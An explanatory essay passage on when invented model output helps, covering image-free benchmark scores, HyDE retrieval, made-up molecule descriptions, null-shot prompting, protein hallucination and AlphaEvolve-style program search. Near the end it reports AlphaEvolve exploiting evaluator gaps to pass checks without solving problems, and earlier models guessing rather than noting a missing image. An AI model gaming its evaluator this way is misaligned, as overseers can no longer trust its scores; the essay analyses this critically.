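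Asadi and colleagues showed how much such clues can help by training a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it scored higher than every large image-reading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favoured this model because it had trained on the benchmark's own training questions. But its score cannot be evidence that it saw the X-rays, because it could not process images.

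For a test score to support the claim that a model sees images, the model must be unlikely to get that score without seeing them. One way to check is to change the image and keep the question the same. If the model gives the same answer for an X-ray with a collapsed lung and one without, it cannot be used to tell those patients apart, even if its average score is high.

A convincing explanation doesn't show that a model saw an image, because models' explanations read much the same with and without one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) argues that even when a model does receive an image, its output alone cannot show whether it relied on it. The paper compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is absent. A match suggests that the model didn't rely on the image but doesn't prove it, since a model that looks carefully at a yellow banana will give the same answer as one that assumes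 bananas are yellow.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. This left only about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Many of the removed questions may still have required the image. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, so lucky guesses alone would remove about half of such questions.

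On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice. This may be because the cleaning keeps only questions on which the model's expectations were wrong, and the model sometimes followed those expectations even when given the image. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures of ability.

### Does inventing an image improve the answer?

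Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 the same questions but told it that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

This looks like a helpful hallucination. The researchers suggest that a model which behaves as though it has an image can draw on patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. But they tested only one model this way, and the instruction to guess may itself have made it less thorough. It would be fairer to tell the model that the image is missing and then ask it to imagine a likely one before answering. If accuracy recovered, the invented image would probably be part of the reason.

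The benefit is a better mark on a test. A doctor who has forgotten to attach a scan needs to know that it is missing, and she gains nothing from a model's skill at working out which answer an examiner would want.

The result also matters to benchmark writers, because they often look for flawed questions by asking models to guess. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer, yet GPT-5.1 still got 48% right without images.

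### What current models see

The models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do much better on images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with images. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. General knowledge helps little, since a letter on a sign can be any colour.

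The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The largest groups were mistakes about position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the visual share at 72%.

The 73% is the share of wrong answers that were visual mistakes, not of all attempts. The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers in total, so about 4,050 were visual mistakes. The models made 316 × 6 × 18 = 34,128 attempts at questions with images, so roughly 12% of those attempts ended in a visual mistake. The rate should be lower in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that had made earlier models fail. Many of the images were also AI-generated.

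Longer reasoning helped little on vision tasks. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions in fours, each a variation on the same task, and measured how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, this figure fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. If a model has misread an image, more reasoning may just build on the mistake.

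GPT-6.2 Astra's top score of 92.4% is by this strict standard. The model's errors fell repeatedly on the same few questions. If they had been scattered at random, its 97.8% accuracy on each try would have given it a score of only about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It had a 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row, and a 97.9% chance of getting it right at least once in four tries.

Asking Astra the same question again is therefore a poor way to catch its mistakes. Looking at the picture works much better, and people in this test typically needed about a minute to answer a visual question. But a blind person who relies on the model to describe a picture can't check it this way without someone else's help.

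## Invented text that helps a model search or classify

A model's invented text can serve as an intermediate step that no person reads. The model writes an imagined passage or description, and a later step uses it to find a document or choose an answer. The text is often false and nobody checks it, but in some experiments it improves the result.

A better result does not by itself show that the falsehood helped. An invented text also contains relevant words, and a longer prompt alone can change a model's output. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the invented text with a corrected copy and with an irrelevant text of the same length. If the invented text does better than the corrected copy, the errors themselves help. If they do equally well and both beat the irrelevant text, the relevant content helps, whether or not it is true.

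### Searching with an imagined answer

Keyword search looks for documents that share words with the query. Dense retrieval instead uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector or embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. To score how well two texts match, dense retrieval multiplies the corresponding numbers in their vectors and adds the results, as with the rows of colour words, but without dividing by the vectors' lengths. But a question often doesn't look much like the document that answers it, and training an encoder to match them usually requires a large collection of queries for which people have marked the relevant documents.

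Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, avoided this with a method called hypothetical document embeddings, or HyDE. They gave each query to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and asked it to write a passage answering the query. An encoder called Contriever turned the passage into a vector, and the system returned the real documents with the best-matching vectors. The search compared one document with another, which Contriever had learned to do without any marked queries.

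The model can write several passages for the same query. If f is the encoder, q is the query and d₁ to d_N are the passages, the search vector is their average:

v = [f(d₁) + f(d₂) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. The model writes that it opened in 1931 after four years of construction, but the right year is 1934. In this simplified example, each vector has three numbers, which measure how much the text concerns bridge building, opening hours and the year 1931. Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings. The question gets (2, 3, 0), because its wording resembles pages about opening hours, and the invented passage gets (6, 1, 2). Their average is (4, 2, 1).

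| Real document | Vector | Score with the question alone | Score with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the bridge | (5, 1, 0) | 13 | 22 |
| Opening hours of a museum | (1, 5, 0) | 17 | 14 |
| Events of 1931 | (1, 0, 5) | 2 | 9 |

A search using only the question returns the museum page, but adding the invented passage makes it return the history of the bridge, where the user can read the correct year. The wrong year in the passage didn't help. It raised the score of the page on 1931 from 4 to 9, which was not enough to put it first. If the passage had said more about 1931, so that its third number was 8 instead of 2, that page would have come first with a score of 24.

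Gao and colleagues expected the encoder to filter out most false details, because it compresses each passage into one vector. They used a standard score from 0 to 100, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. On a set of web searches from 2019, Contriever alone scored 44.5 and HyDE scored 61.3. BM25, a widely used keyword method, scored 50.6, and a version of Contriever trained on marked queries scored 62.1. On searches about COVID-19, HyDE more than doubled Contriever's score, from 27.3 to 59.3, but BM25 did just as well with 59.5. On financial questions the gain was small, from 24.5 to 27.3.

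HyDE did worse when a smaller model wrote the passages. With an 11-billion-parameter model, it scored only 48.9 on the web searches. With the trained version of Contriever, InstructGPT's passages raised the score from 62.1 to 67.4, while the smaller model's lowered it to 60.2. The smaller model presumably made more errors, so these results hint that errors are not useful in themselves. They are only a hint because a weaker model also writes worse in other ways.

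### When the imagined answer is true

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suspected that models write many of these passages by reproducing what they learned from the pages the search is meant to find, rather than inventing them. They tested this on fact-checking, where a system has to find evidence for or against a claim. Seven models wrote passages for the claims in three collections. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether any sentence in a passage followed from the known evidence, ignoring sentences that just repeated the claim.

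With HyDE, 27.6% to 83.5% of passages contained such a sentence, depending on the model and the collection. The table shows how much of the known evidence appeared in the first five search results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages.

| Search method and claims | FEVER (Wikipedia) | SciFact (scientific abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever alone, all claims | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3% | 61.2% |
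| HyDE, passage has a supported sentence | 40.0% | 68.4% |
| HyDE, passage has no supported sentence | 23.4% | 50.8% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that HyDE consistently helped only when the passage contained true evidence. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because they compared HyDE's result on the unsupported claims with Contriever's result on *all* claims. Claims that a model knows nothing about may be harder for any search method. If Contriever alone found only 20% of the evidence for those harder FEVER claims, HyDE helped with them too.

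The researchers also did not sort the passages into true and false ones. A passage with one supported sentence may still contain several errors, and a passage with no supported sentences may be true but about something else. A cleaner test would correct only the wrong names, dates and figures in the same passages, then search again. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues report doing this.

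Results from keyword search suggest that HyDE passages help largely because they contain relevant words. *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE* (2025) used HyDE passages to expand BM25 queries in 14 collections. Weighting the added words by long-established methods, instead of pasting the passage into the query, made HyDE substantially more effective. BM25 matches words whether or not the sentence containing them is true, so a false sentence about the right bridge can match as well as a true one. A wrong year helps only if it also appears in the right document.

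A model that knows little about a subject generates fewer relevant words. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) reports that expansion is less effective when the model is unfamiliar with a query, and that the model may then add things that don't exist. For ambiguous queries, expansion helped find documents about the popular meaning but not the less popular ones. Someone asking about the lesser-known of two bridges with the same name could therefore get worse results with HyDE than without it.

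Engineers still use HyDE, often with precautions. The biomedical system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) can use the imagined answer for vector search and the original question for keyword search, so an invented detail affects only one of the two searches. *AstroGenesis* (2026) tested HyDE on astrophysics papers. When the aim was to find one particular paper, HyDE did not make that paper more likely to appear among the candidates and significantly worsened its ranking. When several papers were relevant, HyDE brought more of them into the candidate pool but did not improve their ranking. The developers plan to use the imagined answer to gather candidates and the original query to rank them.

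Engineers also disagree about how much the model should invent. The HyDE prompt in *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation* (2026) tells the model not to "invent narrow facts not implied by the query". The HyDE prompt for financial documents in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) asks for specific numbers. Running both prompts on the same searches would be an easy way to test whether invented details help or hurt.

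### False descriptions of molecules

In HyDE, the invented passage only guides a search. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, kept the invented text in the prompt when the model made its decision. They gave models molecules written as SMILES strings, which are lines of letters and symbols, and asked for descriptions in ordinary language. They then prompted the models with the string and the description, followed by a yes-or-no question, such as whether the molecule can stop HIV from replicating.

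Seven models wrote descriptions, and each answered the questions with every set, including its own. In the first of three controls, the model saw only the string. In the second, it also saw a description by MolT5, a model built to describe molecules. In the third, it saw facts from PubChem, a public chemical database, such as the molecule's names, formula and weight.

Six of the models scored between 7% and 14% on an automatic measure of how well their descriptions agreed with MolT5's, and ChemLLM, a model trained on chemistry, scored 21%. These scores may exaggerate how false the descriptions were, because MolT5 can also be wrong, and a true statement about something MolT5's description left out would lower the score.

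Yuan and colleagues measured success as the probability that a model rates a random molecule with the property above a random one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over five collections of molecules, using GPT-4o's descriptions, which helped most overall.

| Model answering | String alone | With MolT5 | With PubChem | With GPT-4o's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2% | 54.7% | 60.7% | 52.3% |
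| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 46.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6% | 53.1% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1% | 43.9% | 45.5% | 53.7% |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3% | 48.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 56.5% | 65.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 47.8% | 56.1% | 55.3% |

Six of the seven models did better with GPT-4o's descriptions than with the string alone, and six did better with the PubChem facts than with GPT-4o's descriptions. Accuracy may not be the only reason for PubChem's advantage, since a drug's name may let a model use what it learned in training about the drug's effects.

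Descriptions by the other models were less useful. The description improved on the string alone in 23 of all 49 pairings of a writer with an answering model. Fourteen of those 23 involved Llama-3.1 or Falcon3-Mamba, the two models that did worst with the string alone.

Both of those models started below 50%, so they tended to rank the molecules the wrong way round. Any text that made Falcon3-Mamba answer at random would have raised its average from 44.1% to 50%, more than half of its gain from GPT-4o's descriptions. Reversing its original rankings would have given 55.9%, higher than its score with any description. Testing irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from disrupting the tendency to rank molecules wrongly, but Yuan and colleagues did not do this. They also did not test corrected versions of the descriptions.

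When Llama-3.1 wrote the descriptions at the highest randomness setting instead of the lowest, their agreement with MolT5 fell from 7.9% to 6.8%, and Llama-3.1's average score with them fell from 57.1% to 54.2%. The differences are small, but there is no sign that more error helped.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that false descriptions act as "implicit counterfactuals", imagined variations on a molecule that help the model to generalise. As evidence, they examined the descriptions that helped Falcon3-Mamba to answer correctly and more confidently than it did with any control. In 85% of these, the main kind of error was a wrong account of the molecule's structure. But they give no such figure for the descriptions that did not help, so structural errors may be just as common in those.

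Their results also suggest a more mundane explanation. The next table compares how often "No" was the right answer with how often Llama-3's descriptions helped Falcon3-Mamba.

| Question about the molecule | Molecules tested | "No" is right | Description helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop HIV from replicating? | 4,113 | 95.7% | 83.5% |
| Did it fail clinical trials because it was toxic? | 148 | 92.6% | 81.8% |
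| Could it harm mitochondria, the cell's power source? | 783 | 86.2% | 76.8% |
| Does it have side effects on the reproductive system or breast? | 143 | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| Can it pass from the blood into the brain? | 205 | 16.1% | 17.6% |

The two columns of percentages rise and fall together, as we would expect if almost any description made Falcon3-Mamba more likely to answer "No". The pattern is clearest for Llama-3's descriptions and holds roughly for those of most other models, though not for ChemLLM's. A general tendency to answer "No" would not change the main scores, which depend only on how the model ranks the molecules. But many descriptions would count as "helpful" even though they contained no useful information about the molecule.

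There is also reason for some caution about the numbers. The percentages for all seven writers imply more than 23,000 helpful descriptions for the HIV question alone, but the paper gives a total of 18,872. Only 11 of the 148 drugs in the clinical-trial set had failed because they were toxic. With so few failures, a model that guessed would score more than nine points above or below 50% about a third of the time.

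### Examples that do not exist

Language models have often done better when the prompt includes a few worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use the examples in an "Examples" section for the task, but the prompt contained no such section. They called this null-shot prompting.

The effects varied widely. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, the score rose by 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% for the chat version of Gemini Pro. These are relative changes, so a 45% rise would take a model from 30% correct to about 43%. PaLM 2 improved on seven of the eight tests. GPT-4 Turbo, the most capable of the models, did slightly better on two tests and worse on the other six, and its score on a test of common sense fell by 24%.

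Gemini Pro's score on trivia questions dropped by 64%, apparently because it often replied that there were no examples and gave no answer. A user would want to know that a section was missing, but these replies earned no marks on the test.

It is also unclear whether the successful models hallucinated any examples. On multiple-choice questions, PaLM 2 usually replied with a single letter, so its output contained no examples. Taveekitworachai and colleagues conjecture that models draw on examples from their internal knowledge. They also propose using the gain from null-shot prompting to measure how much a model hallucinates, but this assumes that hallucination causes the gain, which is still in question.

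To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they tried four wordings with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gains on AQuA ranged from 10% to 37%. But all four wordings referred to the missing section, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the false reference. A fairer control would ask the model to think of similar problems and use them, without pretending to have supplied any. It would need several wordings, because small changes can have large effects. Moving the original instruction to the end of the prompt turned a 2% loss on one test into a 69% loss.

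Real examples seem to work better than missing ones. *ChatGPT4PCG 2 Competition* (2024) compared seven ways of asking a model to design video game levels. Prompts with real examples came second, null-shot prompting came fifth, and the plain prompt came last.

Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues later tested something close to the honest control in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). They prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to list relevant examples before answering. Its average score over five tests fell from 40.6% to 26.1%, almost entirely because it produced no usable code on a programming test and scored zero. Its average on the other four tests stayed at 32.6%.

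The researchers then trained five copies of the model on mathematics problems, each with a different prompt, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The copy trained to list examples had the highest average, 47.6%, but the copy trained to reason first averaged 47.0%, and the difference could be due to chance. All five copies beat the original model, so the training probably mattered more than the choice of prompt. Still, the model could benefit from writing examples without being told that some already existed.

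Nobody seems to have published a test of the original null-shot instruction on the models of 2025 and 2026, but related findings make a large benefit unlikely. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that even real worked examples significantly lowered the scores of models trained to reason. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists several similar earlier results, including DeepSeek's finding that examples consistently made its R1 model worse and another team's finding that telling reasoning models to think step by step made almost no difference. If real examples no longer help a model, telling it to use examples that don't exist probably won't help either.

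### Discarding the invention or leaving it in

HyDE discards the invented passage after the search. In the bridge example, the user reads a history of the bridge and never sees the wrong year, 1931. A bad passage can bring up the wrong documents, but it cannot put a false date into them. Finding the right document is also no reason to believe the passage, since the search succeeded here even though the year was wrong. HyDE works without anyone checking whether the passage is true, unlike protein design, where laboratories test the invention itself.

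A false description of a molecule, by contrast, is still in the prompt when the model answers. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) shows that a model can readily adopt a made-up figure. One problem required a total in dollars but gave no price. When the question included the irrelevant remark that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model answered that the total could not be determined. When the question instead included the supposition that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42 without comment.

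That answer is arguably defensible, because a question that begins "Given that" presents what follows as something to accept. But when the questions were about a written passage, models sometimes wrongly attributed the invented figure to the passage, and a reader without the passage could not notice the mistake.

Yuan and colleagues' models answered only "Yes" or "No", which makes such a mistake even harder to notice. If a description wrongly says that a harmless molecule contains a toxic group of atoms, the model may call the molecule toxic for that reason. A chemist who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it came from the real structure or the invented one.

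## Invented proteins and programs that are tested before use

Protein designers and mathematicians have to test what is invented because they want the invention itself, unlike people who search with an imagined passage. Their work includes some of the clearest successes of anything called hallucination, but those successes depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

### Proteins from random sequences

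A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most natural chains fold into a definite shape. Structure-prediction networks such as trRosetta predict this shape from the order of the amino acids, by assigning a probability to each possible distance between each pair of them. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) ran such a network in reverse to find new sequences that the network would confidently predict to fold.

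They took the word "hallucination" from DeepDream, a Google program that adjusts a picture until an image-recognition network responds to it more strongly as, say, a face. The result is the network's version of an ideal face rather than a picture of an actual one. So the word did not originally mean an error in this field. Also, trRosetta is not a language model. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, Anishchenko described the proteins as "just what a computer dreams up".

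The method has five steps:

1. Generate a random sequence of 100 amino acids and have the network predict its distances. For a random sequence, the predictions are vague.
2. Replace one amino acid, chosen at random, and predict again.
3. Score how much the predictions differ from a background, which comes from a second network that does not know the sequence.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 0.1 and halves every 5,000 attempts.
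5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 40,000 attempts.

The main part of the score is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one pair of amino acids it is

Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the predicted probability of a distance, q is its background probability, and one adds up the results for all possible distances. Suppose there are four possible distances, each with a background probability of 25%. A vague prediction of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% scores 0.02. A definite one of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% scores 0.80. Raising the score therefore mostly means making the network more certain.

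Step 4 sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score so that the search can escape from dead ends. At the start, it accepts a drop of 0.05 about 61% of the time, but by the end it almost never does.

A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable protein, so the researchers had bacteria make some of the designs. To choose which ones, they grouped the designs by shape, took high scorers from the larger groups, and rejected those with visible faults.

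| Stage | Number of designs |
|---|---|
| Generated by computer | 2,000 |
| Chosen for production in bacteria | 129 |
| Gave well-behaved proteins with the expected kinds of structure | 27 |
| Structure solved in detail | 3 |

The 27 successes are 21% of the designs tested. For most of them, the evidence is how they absorb polarised light, which shows roughly how much of a protein consists of coils or flat sheets but not its exact shape. The three solved structures are much stronger evidence. They closely matched the predictions, although the researchers had altered the surface of one protein first.

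Many of the other designs clumped together. Natural proteins often work in groups, joined at water-repelling patches, and the network was trained on such proteins. It seems to have put similar patches on designs meant to stay single. When the researchers replaced the patches in some of the clumping designs, several stopped clumping.

They had also checked all 129 designs with Rosetta, physics-based software that hadn't been used to create them. For 82 (64%), its simulations reached a shape close to the predicted one. That rate is about three times the success rate in the laboratory, partly because simulating a single chain can't show whether many copies will stick together.

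### Proteins that have to bind

Designers now usually want a protein that attaches to a particular target, such as PD-L1, which some cancer drugs block. *TorchCraft* (2026) describes a descendant of the 2021 method, still called a "hallucination framework", that adjusts sequences using AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction model. Its developers generated 3,000 small proteins for each of four targets, and laboratory tests of selected designs found binders for all four. They also designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, for four targets and found binders for each.

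Other recent papers report high success rates. *SeedProteo* (2025) reports that 70–80% of designs bound in tests of ten per target for two targets. In *ProteoCraft* (2026), 29 of 35 small proteins (83%) bound to PD-L1, and four of nine nanobodies bound to another target. The nine nanobodies exclude any designs that the researchers could not produce well enough to test. These binding rates are not directly comparable with the 21% from 2021, which measured folding.

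SeedProteo's developers generated several thousand designs per target and tested only ten that had passed computer checks. The 70–80% success rate therefore applies to generation and selection together, and nobody knows how many of the untested designs would have bound. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2025) argues in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that scientists should judge the reliability of this whole workflow, not just of the generator.

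Testing can also improve the generator's later proposals, which it did not do in the imaginary case of a source that is right 5% of the time. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that bind to a target, and received laboratory results after each round. For the blood-clotting protein thrombin, none of 167 new designs worked in the first round, 54 of 208 (26%) in the second, and 131 of 311 (42%) in the third.

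For myoglobin, a muscle protein, the rate fell from 10.2% to 3.7%, then rose to 33.5%. It fell when a further check excluded strands that stuck to the surrounding material rather than to the protein. A less careful laboratory test would have counted those strands as successes.

### Programs that have to run

Mathematicians can often test an invention much more easily. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, published in 2023 by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an evaluator that "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas". They applied it to the cap set problem, which concerns points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to find the largest set in which no three points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate.

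In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a valid set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which counts as (0,0).

The language model does not propose the set directly. It writes a short function that ranks the points, and a fixed program goes down the ranking, adding each point that does not break the rule. In two dimensions every ranking leads to four points, the maximum. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and a good ranking can produce a much larger set than a bad one. FunSearch improves the ranking by repeating a loop:

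1. The system picks two earlier functions, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
2. The language model writes a new function meant to improve on them.
3. The evaluator runs the function, checks that the resulting set is valid and counts its points.
4. The system discards functions that fail, take too long or produce an invalid set, and stores the rest with their scores.

FunSearch found a valid set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs found a set this large, and the results in the paper took about a million samples from the model. The model's suggestions were very unreliable, but the record is beyond doubt because a computer can quickly check the set. The 512 points form 130,816 pairs, and for each pair only one third point would break the rule, so the computer just has to confirm that none of those third points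 is in the set. The score depends only on the set the model's function produces, so it is unaffected by anything the model claims about the function.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended this loop from single functions to whole program files. The system can try each program on easy tests before spending time on hard ones. The researchers gave it more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice (7 × 7 = 49).

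Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have reached any one of these results in a few months, but the team often needed only a day or two.

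Google also runs some of AlphaEvolve's programs. Google Cloud says one of them recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources by scheduling tasks better.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better when it occasionally used cheaper models than when it used only expensive ones. They suggest that the cheaper models add variety, although their ideas are generally worse. If so, these ideas help because they are varied, and a better model that produced equally varied ideas might do better still.

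### Proofs that a computer can check

A program can score well on every case tested and still fail on the next, so mathematicians need a proof to be certain that a result holds in general. Georgiev and colleagues obtained one for a problem about the smallest sets that contain a line in every direction in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and another Google system, Deep Think, proved that it works. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

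This was possible only because the proof was fairly elementary. The four-dimensional argument was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. In 2026, AI systems produced Lean-checked proofs of far harder results.

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* holds that any AI method for making mathematical discoveries needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert to certify the result. Lean, a program that checks proofs, is stricter than an expert because it rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, however convincing the step looks. People still have to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

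### Is a proposal a hallucination?

One could object that none of these inventions is a hallucination, because a sequence of amino acids or a function that ranks points is not a statement. Someone who proposes one for testing has not claimed anything that could be false.

Rathkopf considers this objection for weather forecasts. A model called SEEDS takes a few conventional forecasts and generates hundreds more, each showing one way the weather might turn out. None of them predicts what will happen, so it is hard to see how one could misrepresent anything. Rathkopf answers that each must at least be possible. If the temperature of a layer of air doesn't fit the pressures above and below it, the forecast presents a physically impossible state as possible.

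The network that hallucinates a protein also predicts the shape its sequence will fold into. Laboratory tests did not confirm the predicted shape for 102 of the 129 designs tested in 2021. FunSearch's ranking functions come with no such prediction, so the objection is stronger for them.

Another reply is that the same process generates both useful proposals and hallucinations. Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, compares generation to drawing a curve through a few fixed points. Many curves fit, and Burger considers gentle bumps between the points creative and wild ones hallucinations, so the difference is one of degree. For example, TorchCraft used AlphaFold 3 to design proteins that bind, but AlphaFold 3 can also invent an orderly structure for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape.

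A proposal is not a hallucination just because the same process also produces hallucinations. If hallucination means output *presented as fact*, then output labelled as a proposal doesn't qualify, as the objection says. The shared origin does explain why users need to test outputs, because they can't tell whether an output is good from how the model produced it.

Whether or not invented proteins are called hallucinations, the benefit in protein design comes from sequences that fold or bind. A failed design costs money and may at best teach the designers something. The successful designs are therefore not evidence that a generator's errors are valuable.

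### Passing the test without solving the problem

A search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep anything that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that checked a condition only at separate points, although the condition was supposed to hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function x(x − 0.1) passes because it is zero at the first two points and positive at the rest, but it breaks the rule at 0.05, where it equals −0.0025. Checking more points would catch this function but would still miss one that is negative only between those points.

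The more proposals a system tries, the more likely it is to find such a gap. If one proposal in a million solves the problem and one in 10,000 passes by exploiting the evaluator, only about 1% of the proposals that pass are real solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. An evaluator may be quick to write, but finding the requirements it is missing takes much longer.

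Protein designers face a similar problem when they use one prediction network to judge designs made with another, or even with the same one. TorchCraft's computer evaluation used the same version of AlphaFold 3 that had guided the designs. If that network overrates a feature, designs may both acquire the feature and score well because of it. TorchCraft's developers therefore warn against reading these pass rates as experimental success rates.

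*ProtDBench* (2026) reports that success rates fell substantially when the same protein designs were scored with a different network, and that almost no designs passed for several difficult targets. It attributes the lower rates to that network's more conservative confidence scores. The drop therefore shows that pass rates depend on the network used for scoring, not that the designs would fail in a laboratory.

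### More candidates than laboratories can test

Even a perfect test is of limited use if it is too slow or expensive to apply to most candidates. Rathkopf notes that there are 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, but a laboratory might test a few dozen designs. *Deep learning–enabled scaffolding of spatial arrays of PfCSP epitopes* describes proteins designed with a later form of hallucination to display part of a malaria parasite. Of the 46 designs that passed computer filters, the researchers picked 19 by hand for laboratory screening.

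The gap between predictions and available tests is much larger for crystals. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures predicted by its GNoME system, and singled out about 380,000 as the most stable. A laboratory that made and tested ten of those a day would need about a century to finish. A prediction that a crystal is stable is a reason to try making it, but the crystal doesn't count as a new material until someone succeeds.

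Computer filtering can also reject a design that would have worked, and nobody learns of the mistake. Burger considers this loss acceptable because older screening methods carried the same risk.

People can sometimes trust an output that nobody has tested individually. AlphaFold 3 generates several candidate structures, ranks them, and gives each part of the top-ranked one a confidence score. Its developers tested these scores on proteins left out of the training data, and low scores tended to mark the regions without a fixed shape. A high score gives a biologist some evidence of how reliable such predictions are, even if no one has determined that protein's structure by experiment.

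SEEDS reduces the risk by using many forecasts. If five of its 512 forecasts wrongly show a storm, the apparent chance of a storm rises by only about one percentage point, but it rises by nearly 20 points if the same fault affects 100 of them. Rathkopf's defence therefore requires hallucinated forecasts to be neither too common nor too strongly correlated.

### Generated data in place of measurements

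Burger's main concern is omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. A laboratory loses time and money if a model suggests a drug target that turns out to be useless. But when researchers treat model-generated data as measurements, an invented pattern can become evidence for a biological effect that doesn't exist. Burger adds in Öz's *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (2026), an August news report on his article, that the usual danger is a model distorting real data at some stage of a long analysis, where the investigator would have trouble noticing, rather than producing an obviously fabricated finding.

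Generated data can mislead even if every value looks realistic. Suppose researchers measure a protein in ten patients, and the average is 0.6 units above normal, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error, which indicates how far the average might be off by chance, is 2 ÷ √10 = 0.63. The difference is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose they train a model on the ten patients and use it to generate 90 more with the same average and spread. If they count all 100 as real, the standard error becomes 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2. The difference is now three standard errors, which most researchers would take as good evidence of an effect. But they have learned nothing new about the disease, because all their information still comes from the same ten patients.

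Burger proposes that researchers use a model only in ways that would not lead to a false discovery even if it hallucinated and nobody noticed. He lists ten uses that he thinks can meet this standard. The most straightforward is choosing candidates for later laboratory tests.

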